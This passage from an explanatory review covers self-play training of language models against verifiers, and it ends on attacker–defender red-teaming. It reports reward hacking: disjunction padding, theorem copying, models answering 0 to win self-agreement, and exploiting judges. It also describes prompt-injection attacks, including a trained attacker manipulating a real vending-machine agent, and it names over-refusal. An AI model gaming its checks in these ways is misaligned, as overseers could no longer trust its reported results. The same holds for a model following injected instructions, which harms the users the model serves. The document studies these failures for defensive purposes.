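Bailey and colleagues tested this by removing the guide. The proposer began writing theorems with long conclusions made of many claims joined by "or". The share of such theorems rose above 80 percent, from under 10 percent in the original set, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. One likely reason is that a proof of "A or B" needs to establish only one of the two. A proposer can surround an easy claim with irrelevant alternatives so that the solver proves the theorem only some of the time, and the proposer is rewarded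 for theorems like that. The proofs were all valid, and the solver had more solvable problems to train on than before, but they didn't help it with the original theorems.

Removing the guide did modest damage over this length of training. The estimated limit fell from 67.1 to 65.5 percent, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Removing both the guide and the unsolved theorem that each new problem was meant to help with did more harm, leaving self-play no better than reinforcement learning alone. Freezing the proposer, as in AlphaProof, prevented it from degenerating, but the solver soon mastered all the problems it proposed. This version did better than reinforcement learning alone but worse than both versions with a trained proposer and target theorems.

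The guide also depended on human judgment. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, looked for flaws in the generated theorems and instructed the guide to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. Under the final instructions, a theorem whose conclusion contains several unrelated "or" clauses scores zero. The guide stopped a form of hacking that people had already noticed, but a proposer might find others over a longer run.

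*CompassPlay* replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how useful a task would be. Training on any task pushes the solver's parameters in some direction, called the gradient. The method compares the gradient from a proposed task, $g(\tilde{x})$, with the gradient from a reference task that represents the skill wanted, $g_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r = \frac{\langle g(\tilde{x}),\, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g(\tilde{x}) \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

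The reward is 1 if both tasks push in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. With mathematics problems as the reference, the method beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics.

In Lean, the reference was a proof of an already solved theorem, which the proposer could read. The proposer learned to submit the same theorem again, because that was the surest way to match the proof's gradient. By round 75, 96 percent of its eligible theorems were near-copies, many differing only in the names of variables. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty brought copying below 0.5 percent. The corrected method solved 2,031 of Bailey and colleagues' theorems, against 2,010 with the difficulty reward, and matched the difficulty reward's final result with 40 percent less computing. Each method ran only once, so the difference of 21 theorems could be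 chance.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, worked out when this kind of self-play could continue indefinitely. They represent mathematics as an infinite network in which a link joins two theorems if any prover of the kind being trained would succeed about equally often on both. The proposer moves at random from known theorems to their neighbours. The main condition is that, for some constant κ and every finite set of theorems $A$,

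$$\kappa\, |\partial A| \ge \deg(A)$$

where $|\partial A|$ counts the links that lead out of $A$ and $\deg(A)$ adds up the links of all its members. In other words, some minimum share of the links always leads to new territory. Each round can then add theorems in proportion to those already proved, so the number of provable theorems grows exponentially. A cluster with very few links to the rest of mathematics would break the condition, and Chen and Li do not establish that real mathematics satisfies it.

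Even exponential growth might be worthless, because the new theorems could all be ever longer arithmetic exercises. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, which counts the theorems within a few steps of something the prover can already prove. A prover that can prove theorems in two distant areas scores higher than one that can prove the same number in a single area. Exponential growth could also be compatible with Bailey and colleagues' levelling curve, because a prover can keep adding theorems without getting closer to the ones people want proved.

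### The 2026 proofs

The most impressive machine-checked mathematics so far may not come from self-play. Machine-checked proofs can also come from a model trained with RLVR only on human-written problems, or from search, in which a model with fixed parameters attempts one problem a great many times.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". The result settles one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Quanta Magazine reported that the proof had passed a formal check in Lean. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem at a cost of millions of dollars, using an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's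 account, which Willison quotes, the agents took 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens (word fragments). GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

All of these figures describe a search by an existing model, and they don't show which problems it had trained on or who wrote those problems. The timing also indicates that Lean checked the complete proof only after the discovery, so that check can't have guided the search. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, notes that several other conjectures that AI recently settled also came with Lean proofs. For the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, OpenAI reported that outside mathematicians had checked its model's disproof of the prevailing belief.

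These results show that AI can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but they don't show how much self-play contributed. The training methods for the self-play experiments described above are public, but those experiments compared small models with other models, so they don't show that the models outperform skilled humans. In Go and Stratego, by contrast, the developers published both the training method and the superhuman results.

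### New ability or better use of old ability?

Researchers also dispute whether training against a checker teaches a model anything new. The usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@256 shows roughly how many it can solve at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows during RLVR, and that the base model (the model before this training) could already produce the trained model's lines of reasoning. On this view, RLVR makes good answers more frequent. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in Absolute Zero. Self-play helped when the model had few attempts. With many attempts, the base model caught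 up and moved ahead, but its lead was not statistically significant, so self-play may preserve more of the original range than ordinary RLVR does.

A simple mechanism could explain the limit. Common RLVR methods score each attempt against the others at the same problem:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's average and standard deviation, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the model then learns nothing from precisely the problems that lie beyond its ability.

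Cai and colleagues got past this limit with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a few of the teacher's worked solutions for 20 problems near the edge of its ability. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This shows that the limit can move, but it is weak evidence that a model could move it alone, because the teacher supplied information the model lacked.

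*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can give a model new abilities without a teacher. The training improves simple steps the model can already do, and these combine into solutions it previously could not produce. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 90 percent, it will complete the proof about a third of the time, which is for practical purposes a new ability, even though each step has only become more reliable.

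Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, provide evidence for both sides. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. RLVR raised pass@1 from 10.3 to 19.8 percent, but at 256 attempts the trained and base models were nearly level, at 61.4 and 61.6 percent, which fits the sceptical view. However, when they sharpened the base model directly, by sampling more heavily from answers to which it already assigned high probability, its results on these problems did not consistently improve.

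They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This affected only about 4 percent of tokens but recovered 90.5 percent of the gain in pass@1. At 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 percent of the problems, significantly more than the trained model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. RLVR evidently improved the model's choices at important points, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it created lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

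Bailey and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that self-play can go further. Self-play solved more theorems than either repeated sampling from the starting model or reinforcement learning alone. When every attempt at a theorem fails and earns no reward, their proposer replaces it with an easier one that the solver sometimes proves. As the solver got closer to proving a given theorem, more of the related practice problems became suitable for training, as one would expect if they were helping it reach the proof. The claim that the base model sets a fixed ceiling therefore looks too strong for long self-play in Lean, though it describes many shorter experiments fairly well.

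The value of making a model more reliable on a single attempt depends on whether a checker is available when the model is in use. With Lean, a user can ask for 256 proofs and keep any that pass, so better reliability mainly saves computing. Someone using a model to look for an unknown flaw in an AI system may have no way to tell which of 256 reports is right. For that user, better reliability would be valuable even if training had added no new ability.

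## How strong must a verifier be?

Lean never accepts an invalid proof, but most verifiers accept some wrong answers. How many such mistakes a verifier can make and still be useful depends on how often the model succeeds. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are correct, $t$ the rate at which the verifier accepts correct attempts, and $f$ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The correct share of the accepted attempts is then

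$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose 1 percent of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts every correct one ($t$ is 100 percent). If it also accepts 1 percent of the wrong attempts ($f$ is 1 percent), only about half of the attempts it accepts are correct, because wrong attempts outnumber correct ones 99 to 1. Reducing $f$ to 0.01 percent raises the correct share to about 99 percent. The table gives the correct share in other cases, with $t$ still at 100 percent.

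| Attempts that are correct | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

A verifier that is good enough for an easy task can therefore be useless for a hard one. Self-play makes this worse because a proposer like the one in Absolute Zero gets the most reward for tasks that the solver rarely completes, which keeps $p$ low. Rejecting correct attempts does less damage than accepting incorrect ones. If 1 percent of attempts are correct ($p$) and the verifier accepts 0.01 percent of the incorrect ones ($f$), it can reject half of the correct attempts and 98 percent of those it accepts will still be correct. Verus, the proof checker for Rust programs, errs only by rejecting correct attempts.

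Checking each attempt twice would reduce $f$ from 1 percent to 0.01 percent if the two checks made independent mistakes, but it would not reduce $f$ at all if the same wrong attempts passed both times. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had a model judge each of its own solutions several times. Requiring more of the verdicts to agree made the judgments more accurate, but very strict requirements left few examples to train on.

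### Why the error rate rises during training

The rate $f$ is an average over the wrong attempts that a model currently makes, so it can change even if the verifier stays the same. For example, the verifier that accepts 1 percent of wrong attempts might accept only those that use a single trick, which always fools it. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct, 99 use the trick and 9,801 are ordinary mistakes. The correct attempts and the tricks earn the same reward, so training makes both more common. Once the ordinary mistakes have disappeared, about half of the attempts are correct and half use the trick. Every remaining wrong attempt passes, so $f$ has risen from 1 percent to 100 percent.

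Training against a verifier often teaches a model to fool it more than to answer correctly. A single trick may work on every question, which makes it easier to learn than correct answers that each take separate work. In the DeepMind experiment with a model as judge, impersonating the judge was such a trick. A verifier's error rate before training therefore does not reliably predict its error rate afterwards, unless the measurement includes attempts optimised to fool it.

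### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Some verifiers with high error rates still train models well. Suppose that every correct attempt has the same chance $t$ of acceptance and every wrong attempt the same chance $f$. If $r$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

$$f + (t - f)\,r$$

Common RLVR methods compare each attempt with others at the same problem, which cancels the constant $f$ and leaves the true signal multiplied by $t - f$. If $t$ is larger than $f$, random mistakes weaken the signal but do not change its average direction. If $f$ is larger, training pushes the model towards wrong answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Rad and colleagues that learning reverses at this point. It also cites an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which models trained with up to 15 percent verifier noise kept most of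 the performance achieved with a clean verifier.

This seems to conflict with the acceptance formula, under which half of the rewarded attempts can be wrong even when $t$ is 100 times $f$. But the formula only counts wrong attempts, while training adds up the effects of all rewarded attempts on the model's parameters. If the wrong attempts err in many unrelated ways, their effects mostly cancel out, while the effects of correct attempts tend to reinforce one another. The errors don't cancel out for someone who acts directly on the accepted answers, so a verifier can be good enough for training but too weak to decide which of a model's reports to believe.

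Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how well errors cancel by comparing a model's gradients under correct labels and various faulty ones. Flipping up to 30 percent of the correct labels at random left the average gradient direction intact. Flipping the same share by a rule that picked out the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones destroyed that direction. Rewards from a learned reward model, which tends to prefer certain kinds of response on every question, also gave a measurably worse direction.

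Their analysis explains the difference. If a share $\varepsilon$ of problems has wrong labels, then in very large batches the misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct update, approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

Here, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how consistently each points in the same direction across problems. If the errors have no common direction, $\rho_e$ is zero and a large enough batch removes the misdirection, however many labels are wrong, but no batch size removes it if the errors share a direction. Optimising against a verifier tends to produce shared errors, because a trick that works on many problems earns more reward than a mistake that happens to pass once.

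### Rewards from self-agreement

The easiest verifier to obtain for a language model is its own consistency. In majority voting, the model answers a question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one, so nobody needs to know the true answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, with 32 attempts at each question. On two of their three training sets, its best accuracy on new problems was about the same as that of a model trained on true answers.

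The third set, of about 17,400 competition problems, was harder. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while accuracy with true answers kept improving gradually. The self-agreement reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question, which is an optimal strategy when the reward depends only on agreement.

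*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that correctly calculated the quantity needed to prepare a sucrose solution, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because every other attempt at the same question also ended in 0. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority-vote training also led to correct reasoning followed by a final answer of 0.

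There are two accounts of what rewarding self-agreement does before it fails. In one, training only makes the model more confident in answers it already favours. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that majority-vote rewards push the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion. As Pu and colleagues summarise it, such rewards succeed when the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fail when it doesn't.

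The other account, from Wilson and colleagues, is that training on one question also improves the model's answers to others. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions, yet the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them. Held-out problems also switched from a wrong to a correct majority answer about three times as often as expected by chance.

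Wilson and colleagues' account explains the early gains better and suggests why those gains end. Early mistakes are specific to individual questions and largely cancel out, but answering 0 to everything is the same mistake on every question, so it doesn't cancel. Wilson and colleagues found that errors were no more aligned than chance at the start of training or after 10 and 20 steps. Those measurements may have come too early to show the problem, since Shafayat and colleagues' model took hundreds of steps to collapse. Even without a collapse, training on true answers finished ahead in Wilson and colleagues' comparison.

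Shafayat and colleagues tested several remedies. Stopping training at the right time preserved nearly all of the gain, and correct answers for 1 percent of the training problems were enough to find that time. Taking the majority answers from the original model also kept training stable, because the model could no longer change the answers it was graded against. Using only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. *Co-rewarding* compares answers to a question with answers to a reworded version of it, which makes agreement harder to fake.

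### Controlling which tasks enter training

All the problems in those experiments had definite answers, but in self-play the proposer may write problems that have none. Pu and colleagues investigated this with a version of Absolute Zero's deduction task, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. They separated two functions of a verifier, scoring answers and controlling which tasks enter training. For the second, they used a gate that admitted a task only if the program ran successfully and produced the same output twice.

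They also varied the rewards. They rewarded the solver either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts. They rewarded the proposer for difficulty, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators, where every accepted expression has exactly one whole-number result.

| Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Gate | Python accuracy | Toy-language accuracy |
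|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Self-agreement | True output | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Self-agreement | Own claim | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| True output | Own claim | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Self-agreement | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Self-agreement | Own claim | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| None (before training) | None | None | 0.14 | 0.53 |

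In Python, every run with the gate improved greatly and every run without it fell almost to zero, even when the solver's reward came from running the program. The proposer had filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or the display of decimals. Such a program may return a different output each time it runs, so the solver has no single correct answer to predict. In the toy language, which cannot produce ambiguous programs, solvers with true rewards stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate, while solvers rewarded for self-agreement got worse.

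When the solver was rewarded for self-agreement and there was no gate, using true outputs in the proposer's reward made the Python solver collapse faster. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, so the solver's attempts could more easily converge on the same wrong answer. In the toy language, however, the solver ended with higher accuracy when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it didn't.

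Pu and colleagues probably overgeneralize when they conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability whatever the reward. The competition problems used by Shafayat and colleagues would pass any reasonable test of having a definite answer, yet training that rewarded self-agreement still collapsed on them. Pu and colleagues' task, predicting a program's output, may be easier than solving those problems, and easier problems delayed collapse for Shafayat and colleagues. Pu and colleagues also gave ten times the weight to the penalty for drifting from the original model. Their experiment clearly shows that a good reward cannot rescue training on tasks that have no right answer.

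The gate also had to be strict. Pu and colleagues used self-agreement as the solver's reward and let through a fixed share of the tasks the gate should have rejected. A 5 percent leak widened the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44, although accuracy on test problems barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20 percent leak, but fell to 0.004 with a 40 percent leak. That collapse was not visible in the average across this and other kinds of test, which was still 0.329 after the 40 percent leak, slightly above its starting point.

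In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5 percent. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 when the gate stayed strict throughout. A 5 percent leak from the start had only a small effect, which is hard to reconcile with this result, so the exact level at which leaks become dangerous is uncertain. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model can tolerate looser checks once it has learned the task.

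Even with a perfect gate, the solver eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and the solver made slower gains by practising on old ones. Loosening the gate did not help because there were too few tasks of suitable difficulty.

### How far a model gets by judging itself

Majority voting makes little use of a model's ability to find mistakes. Qi and colleagues tested richer forms of self-judgment on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. A model judged its own solutions and was trained to favor the ones it had judged correct over the ones it had judged wrong. The researchers compared this with an oracle, the same training with labels from the true solutions.

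Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 began at 31.0 percent. One round of self-judgment raised it to 40.7 percent, three rounds to 44.1 percent, and training on easy puzzles before harder ones to 44.8 percent. One round with the oracle raised it to 46.6 percent, and two rounds that moved from easy to harder puzzles raised it to 53.3 percent. Self-judgment achieved about 62 percent of the oracle's gain in both the one-round and the easy-to-hard comparison. The gains from self-judgment had started to level off, while another round with the oracle still helped considerably.

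A 12-billion-parameter model did better. When it revised its solutions in response to its own criticism, it reached 52.8 percent, close to the oracle's 53.6 percent. But it had started at 47.5 percent, and the oracle figure comes from a single round of training. A second round greatly improved the 4-billion-parameter model's score. The result suggests that larger models are better critics of their own work, but not that self-criticism would stay close to the oracle over longer training. A 1-billion-parameter model gained nothing from the method and often turned correct solutions into wrong ones.

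Qi and colleagues also found that self-judgment raised pass@1 but hardly changed pass@32, so it mostly helped the model choose among solutions it could already produce. On broader mathematics problems, where a flawed argument can look convincing, the gains were much smaller, at 1.6 points on one benchmark.

### Test-Time Self-Play

The strongest evidence against needing a verifier comes from *Test-Time Self-Play: Scaling without a Verifier* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026). For each difficult programming problem, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on related problems it wrote itself, without any check on its attempts at the target problem.

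The proposer reads the target, drafts a related practice problem and writes a reference program for it. It then rewrites the problem statement to fit what that program actually does, and supplies test inputs. Running the reference program on those inputs produces the answer key. The solver earns 1 if its program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. If $\bar{r}$ is the solver's average success rate on a practice problem, the proposer's reward is

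$$1 - 2\left|\bar{r} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

which is highest for problems that the solver gets right half the time. In one case, the target asked for the largest common divisor obtainable from groups of numbers in a list. The practice problems covered parts of the solution, such as finding the largest number that divides at least a given count of the list's members.

With no verifier for the target, this self-play training raised average accuracy by 35 percentage points. Yoshiyama and colleagues compared it with repeated sampling, majority voting and a method that revises the model's instructions after feedback. All three got worse as the verifier for the target got weaker, while self-play stayed about level and did best at every strength tested. Majority voting did slightly better than self-play on problems where the correct solution was already the model's most common one, but much worse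 where it was the second most common.

The method uses a verifier only on the practice problems, where Python checks whether each solution works, as in Absolute Zero. So the experiment shows that a model can improve on a task nobody can check if it can practise on closely related tasks that a machine can check. It is much weaker evidence about tasks for which no such practice exists.

The gains also nearly vanished on the hardest problems, where the untrained model succeeded in at most 10 percent of its attempts. Self-play made the model more reliable at skills it already had but did not give it missing ones. On these problems, sampling from the untrained model with a strong verifier did slightly better than self-play, because the verifier could pick out the rare correct program.

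### Is checking easier than doing?

Many hopes for scalable oversight rest on the idea that people can check work they could not do. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes this in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He traces the idea to a class of computational problems called NP. He argues that it is circular to say checking is easier than solving in that class, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

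His counterexample is that anyone can write a computer program that stops running, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. A commenter offered a simpler case. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but confirming that a given large number is the product of exactly two primes means factoring it, which is hard.

Christiano replied that someone who delegates work can refuse whatever is too hard to check. If they ask for a program that stops, they can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. He also argued from everyday experience that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it.

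Wentworth answered that reviewers seem efficient only because nobody expects them to catch every problem. Checking becomes hard when an adversary is looking for whatever the checker will miss, and when the claim covers every possible input, as with "this software is secure". Christiano agreed that confirming the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But he argued that checking a specific claim of insecurity is usually easy. If one AI system hides a flaw and another points it out, a person only needs to confirm it.

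They then disagreed about whether some flaws are hard to recognise even after someone has pointed them out. Christiano said he had looked at entries in a contest for code that hides malicious behaviour, and that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once told where they were. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the hard cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if nobody can follow an argument that a program is vulnerable, the person making it can still prove the point by attacking the program.

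Wentworth is right about the adversary in self-play, because optimising a model against a verifier produces attempts that exploit the verifier's mistakes, even if nobody intended to deceive it. Christiano's reply identifies the claims that can survive this pressure as those that come with a demonstration, such as a working attack that proves a flaw exists. No single demonstration proves that no flaws remain, so, as one commenter noted, people who find and fix flaws one at a time never know when they can stop.

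Wentworth later raised a different difficulty in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He believes that most household goods have defects that buyers miss because they don't know what to look for, and he expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same problem. A commenter in the discussion gives an example from software, where it can take as much work to describe exactly what a program should do in a proof tool's formal language as to write the program. Verus can prove that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something the user cares about.

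### The four conditions

Each condition for a strong verifier rules out a failure seen in these experiments or arguments.

A verifier must be based on ground truth. A model's agreement with itself provides none. Running Python provides it for programs with a single output but not for ambiguous ones, so each task needs a definite answer as well as a reliable checker. Test-Time Self-Play shows that related practice tasks can sometimes provide ground truth when the target task has none.

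A verifier must hold up under optimisation, so the relevant value of $f$ is its value after a model has trained against the verifier. Training can tolerate random verifier mistakes, even at fairly high rates, but not mistakes that the model can trigger across many tasks. The practical test is to train a model against the verifier and check whether the reward diverges from a separate measure of accuracy that is not part of it.

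The verifier must be able to score an unlimited supply of new tasks, which a fixed answer key can't do, however accurate it is. The verifier also has to check that each new task is valid, and the tasks have to get harder as the solver improves. In code and mathematics, machines can measure both validity and difficulty. It is harder to measure whether a new task is worth practising, which is why Self-Guided Self-Play needed a guide as well as a proof checker.

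Finally, the verifier must measure what people want. Making it more accurate does not help if it measures the wrong thing. Self-play scores in Hanabi, for example, accurately measure how well an agent plays with copies of itself, but they are the wrong measure when the goal is to play well with people.

| Verifier | Rests on ground truth | Holds up under optimisation | Scores unlimited new tasks | Measures what is wanted |
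|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Winning, but not resistance to unfamiliar attacks |
| Lean | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not their value | Validity of the proof |
| Running code against tests | Yes, if the output is fixed | Only as far as the tests reach | Yes | What the tests cover |
| Fixed answer key | Yes | Mostly | No | The listed answers |
| Majority vote | No | No | Yes | Correctness only at first |
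| Model as judge | No | Not in DeepMind's experiment | Yes | Whatever the judge prefers |

Strength on one condition does not make up for weakness on another, and it can make matters worse. If a model can fool the verifier, an unlimited supply of tasks gives it unlimited practice at doing so. When Shafayat and colleagues used self-agreement to train a model on only 30 competition problems, accuracy improved slightly and then held steady. They suggest that the model quickly settled on an answer to each problem, so every attempt earned the same reward and the model had nothing left to learn. On the large training set, new problems kept arriving, and each one added to the pressure to find an answer that would always win agreement.

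## Can self-play find and fix a model's weaknesses better than human testers?

Red-teaming is the oversight task that most resembles a game, with an attacker, a defender and often a clear result. Developers have long relied on people to attack their models, but people work slowly, and a model trained on their attacks can soon learn to resist those attacks without becoming robust to new ones. In self-play, a second model learns to attack while the first learns to resist.

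Most of this work concerns two kinds of attack. A prompt injection is an attempt to make a model follow instructions it should ignore. The injection is indirect if it sits in something the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. A jailbreak is an attempt to get help that the developer's policy forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon.

### How attacker–defender training works

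Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the method that OpenAI uses. For an indirect prompt injection, one round of training runs as follows:

1. The training program picks a task for the defender, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender send out (simulated) private data.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender and submits one.
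3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack scores zero.
4. The defender meets the attack in the course of its task and carries on working.
5. The attacker earns reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender has to finish its task because it could otherwise win by doing nothing. For example, an assistant could avoid attacks from malicious emails by never opening any email, but then it couldn't help with email.

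Invalid attacks score zero because a real attacker controls very little. Someone might control the text of one web page, for example, but not the search tool that fetches it. If an attacker in training could tamper with things no outsider can reach, it could win easily without teaching the defender anything about real threats. Checks that combine ordinary code with language models therefore limit the attacker to a single tool response or a few unimportant files.

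This rule also keeps the defender's problem solvable. If the attacker replaces an image that the defender needs, for example, the new image must still contain the facts that answer the user's question. The defender can then respond correctly to any valid attack by ignoring the injected instruction and continuing its task. Unlike the proposer in Absolute Zero, the attacker can therefore safely earn full reward when the defender always fails.

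### GPT-Red against human attackers

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker trained in this way. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against a varied population of defenders that were learning alongside it. The run used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented training run devoted to safety.

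The population matters because an attacker with only one opponent often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks that beat one of them did not always beat the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. In a smaller self-play experiment, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. Unlike simple self-play in StarCraft II, this training does not seem to have cycled through the same strategies.

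OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers using a public contest from late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. OpenAI rebuilt the contest internally and set GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, one of the original 13. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and humans in 13 percent.

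OpenAI's figure of 13 percent for human attackers probably measures something narrower than the share of scenarios in which any contestant beat GPT-5.1, such as the average success of a human attack, or covers only some of the scenarios. Contestants beat the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. No model had a lower share, so contestants together must have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least 35 percent of scenarios. GPT-5.1 also joined the contest late and received the fewest attempts. The result shows that GPT-Red is far better than a typical contestant, but not that it would beat the best team given as much time and the same tools.

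Some of GPT-Red's advantage comes from search rather than self-play. GPT-5.5, which wasn't specially trained as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack. It did much better when it could test attacks on the defender and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. On a separate set of ten data-theft tasks, where both models could revise their attacks, they made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red continued to improve.

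GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside simulation. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, and GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy before attacking the real one. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

There is less evidence that GPT-Red invents kinds of attack that people have not thought of. OpenAI credits an early version with finding a novel class of direct injections, called "fake chain-of-thought" attacks. But contestants in the 2025 contest tried a strategy of the same name almost 14,000 times, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red may well have found it independently.

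### How well the defences hold

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, its success rate was below 4 percent. This is an average over attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 84 percent of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack in the contest data, apart from one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success.

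To make some of their tests harder, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole datasets out of training, along with all tasks in which an agent writes software. On these held-out attacks and scenarios, GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender ranged from just over 50 percent to 89 percent. Grading errors explain some of the shortfall. Still, these results are much less reassuring than the 0.05 percent failure rate that OpenAI reports against GPT-Red's direct injections.

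None of these tests used an attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6. In Go, programs that had learned to resist a known attack still lost to newly trained attackers. GPT-Red is harder to resist than a fixed list of attacks because it can revise its attacks during a test, but a successor trained against GPT-5.6 would be even harder to resist.

GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in many ways besides its training against GPT-Red, so a smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence that self-play helps. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker. Defenders became robust fastest, and ended up most robust, when the attacker was learning too. Attackers with fixed parameters produced less robust defenders, even when the attackers could test and revise their attacks.

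### Over-refusal

In jailbreak training, the equivalent of a defender that does nothing is a model that refuses any request that looks suspicious. Three research groups have trained attackers and defenders together on small open models and measured this over-refusal.

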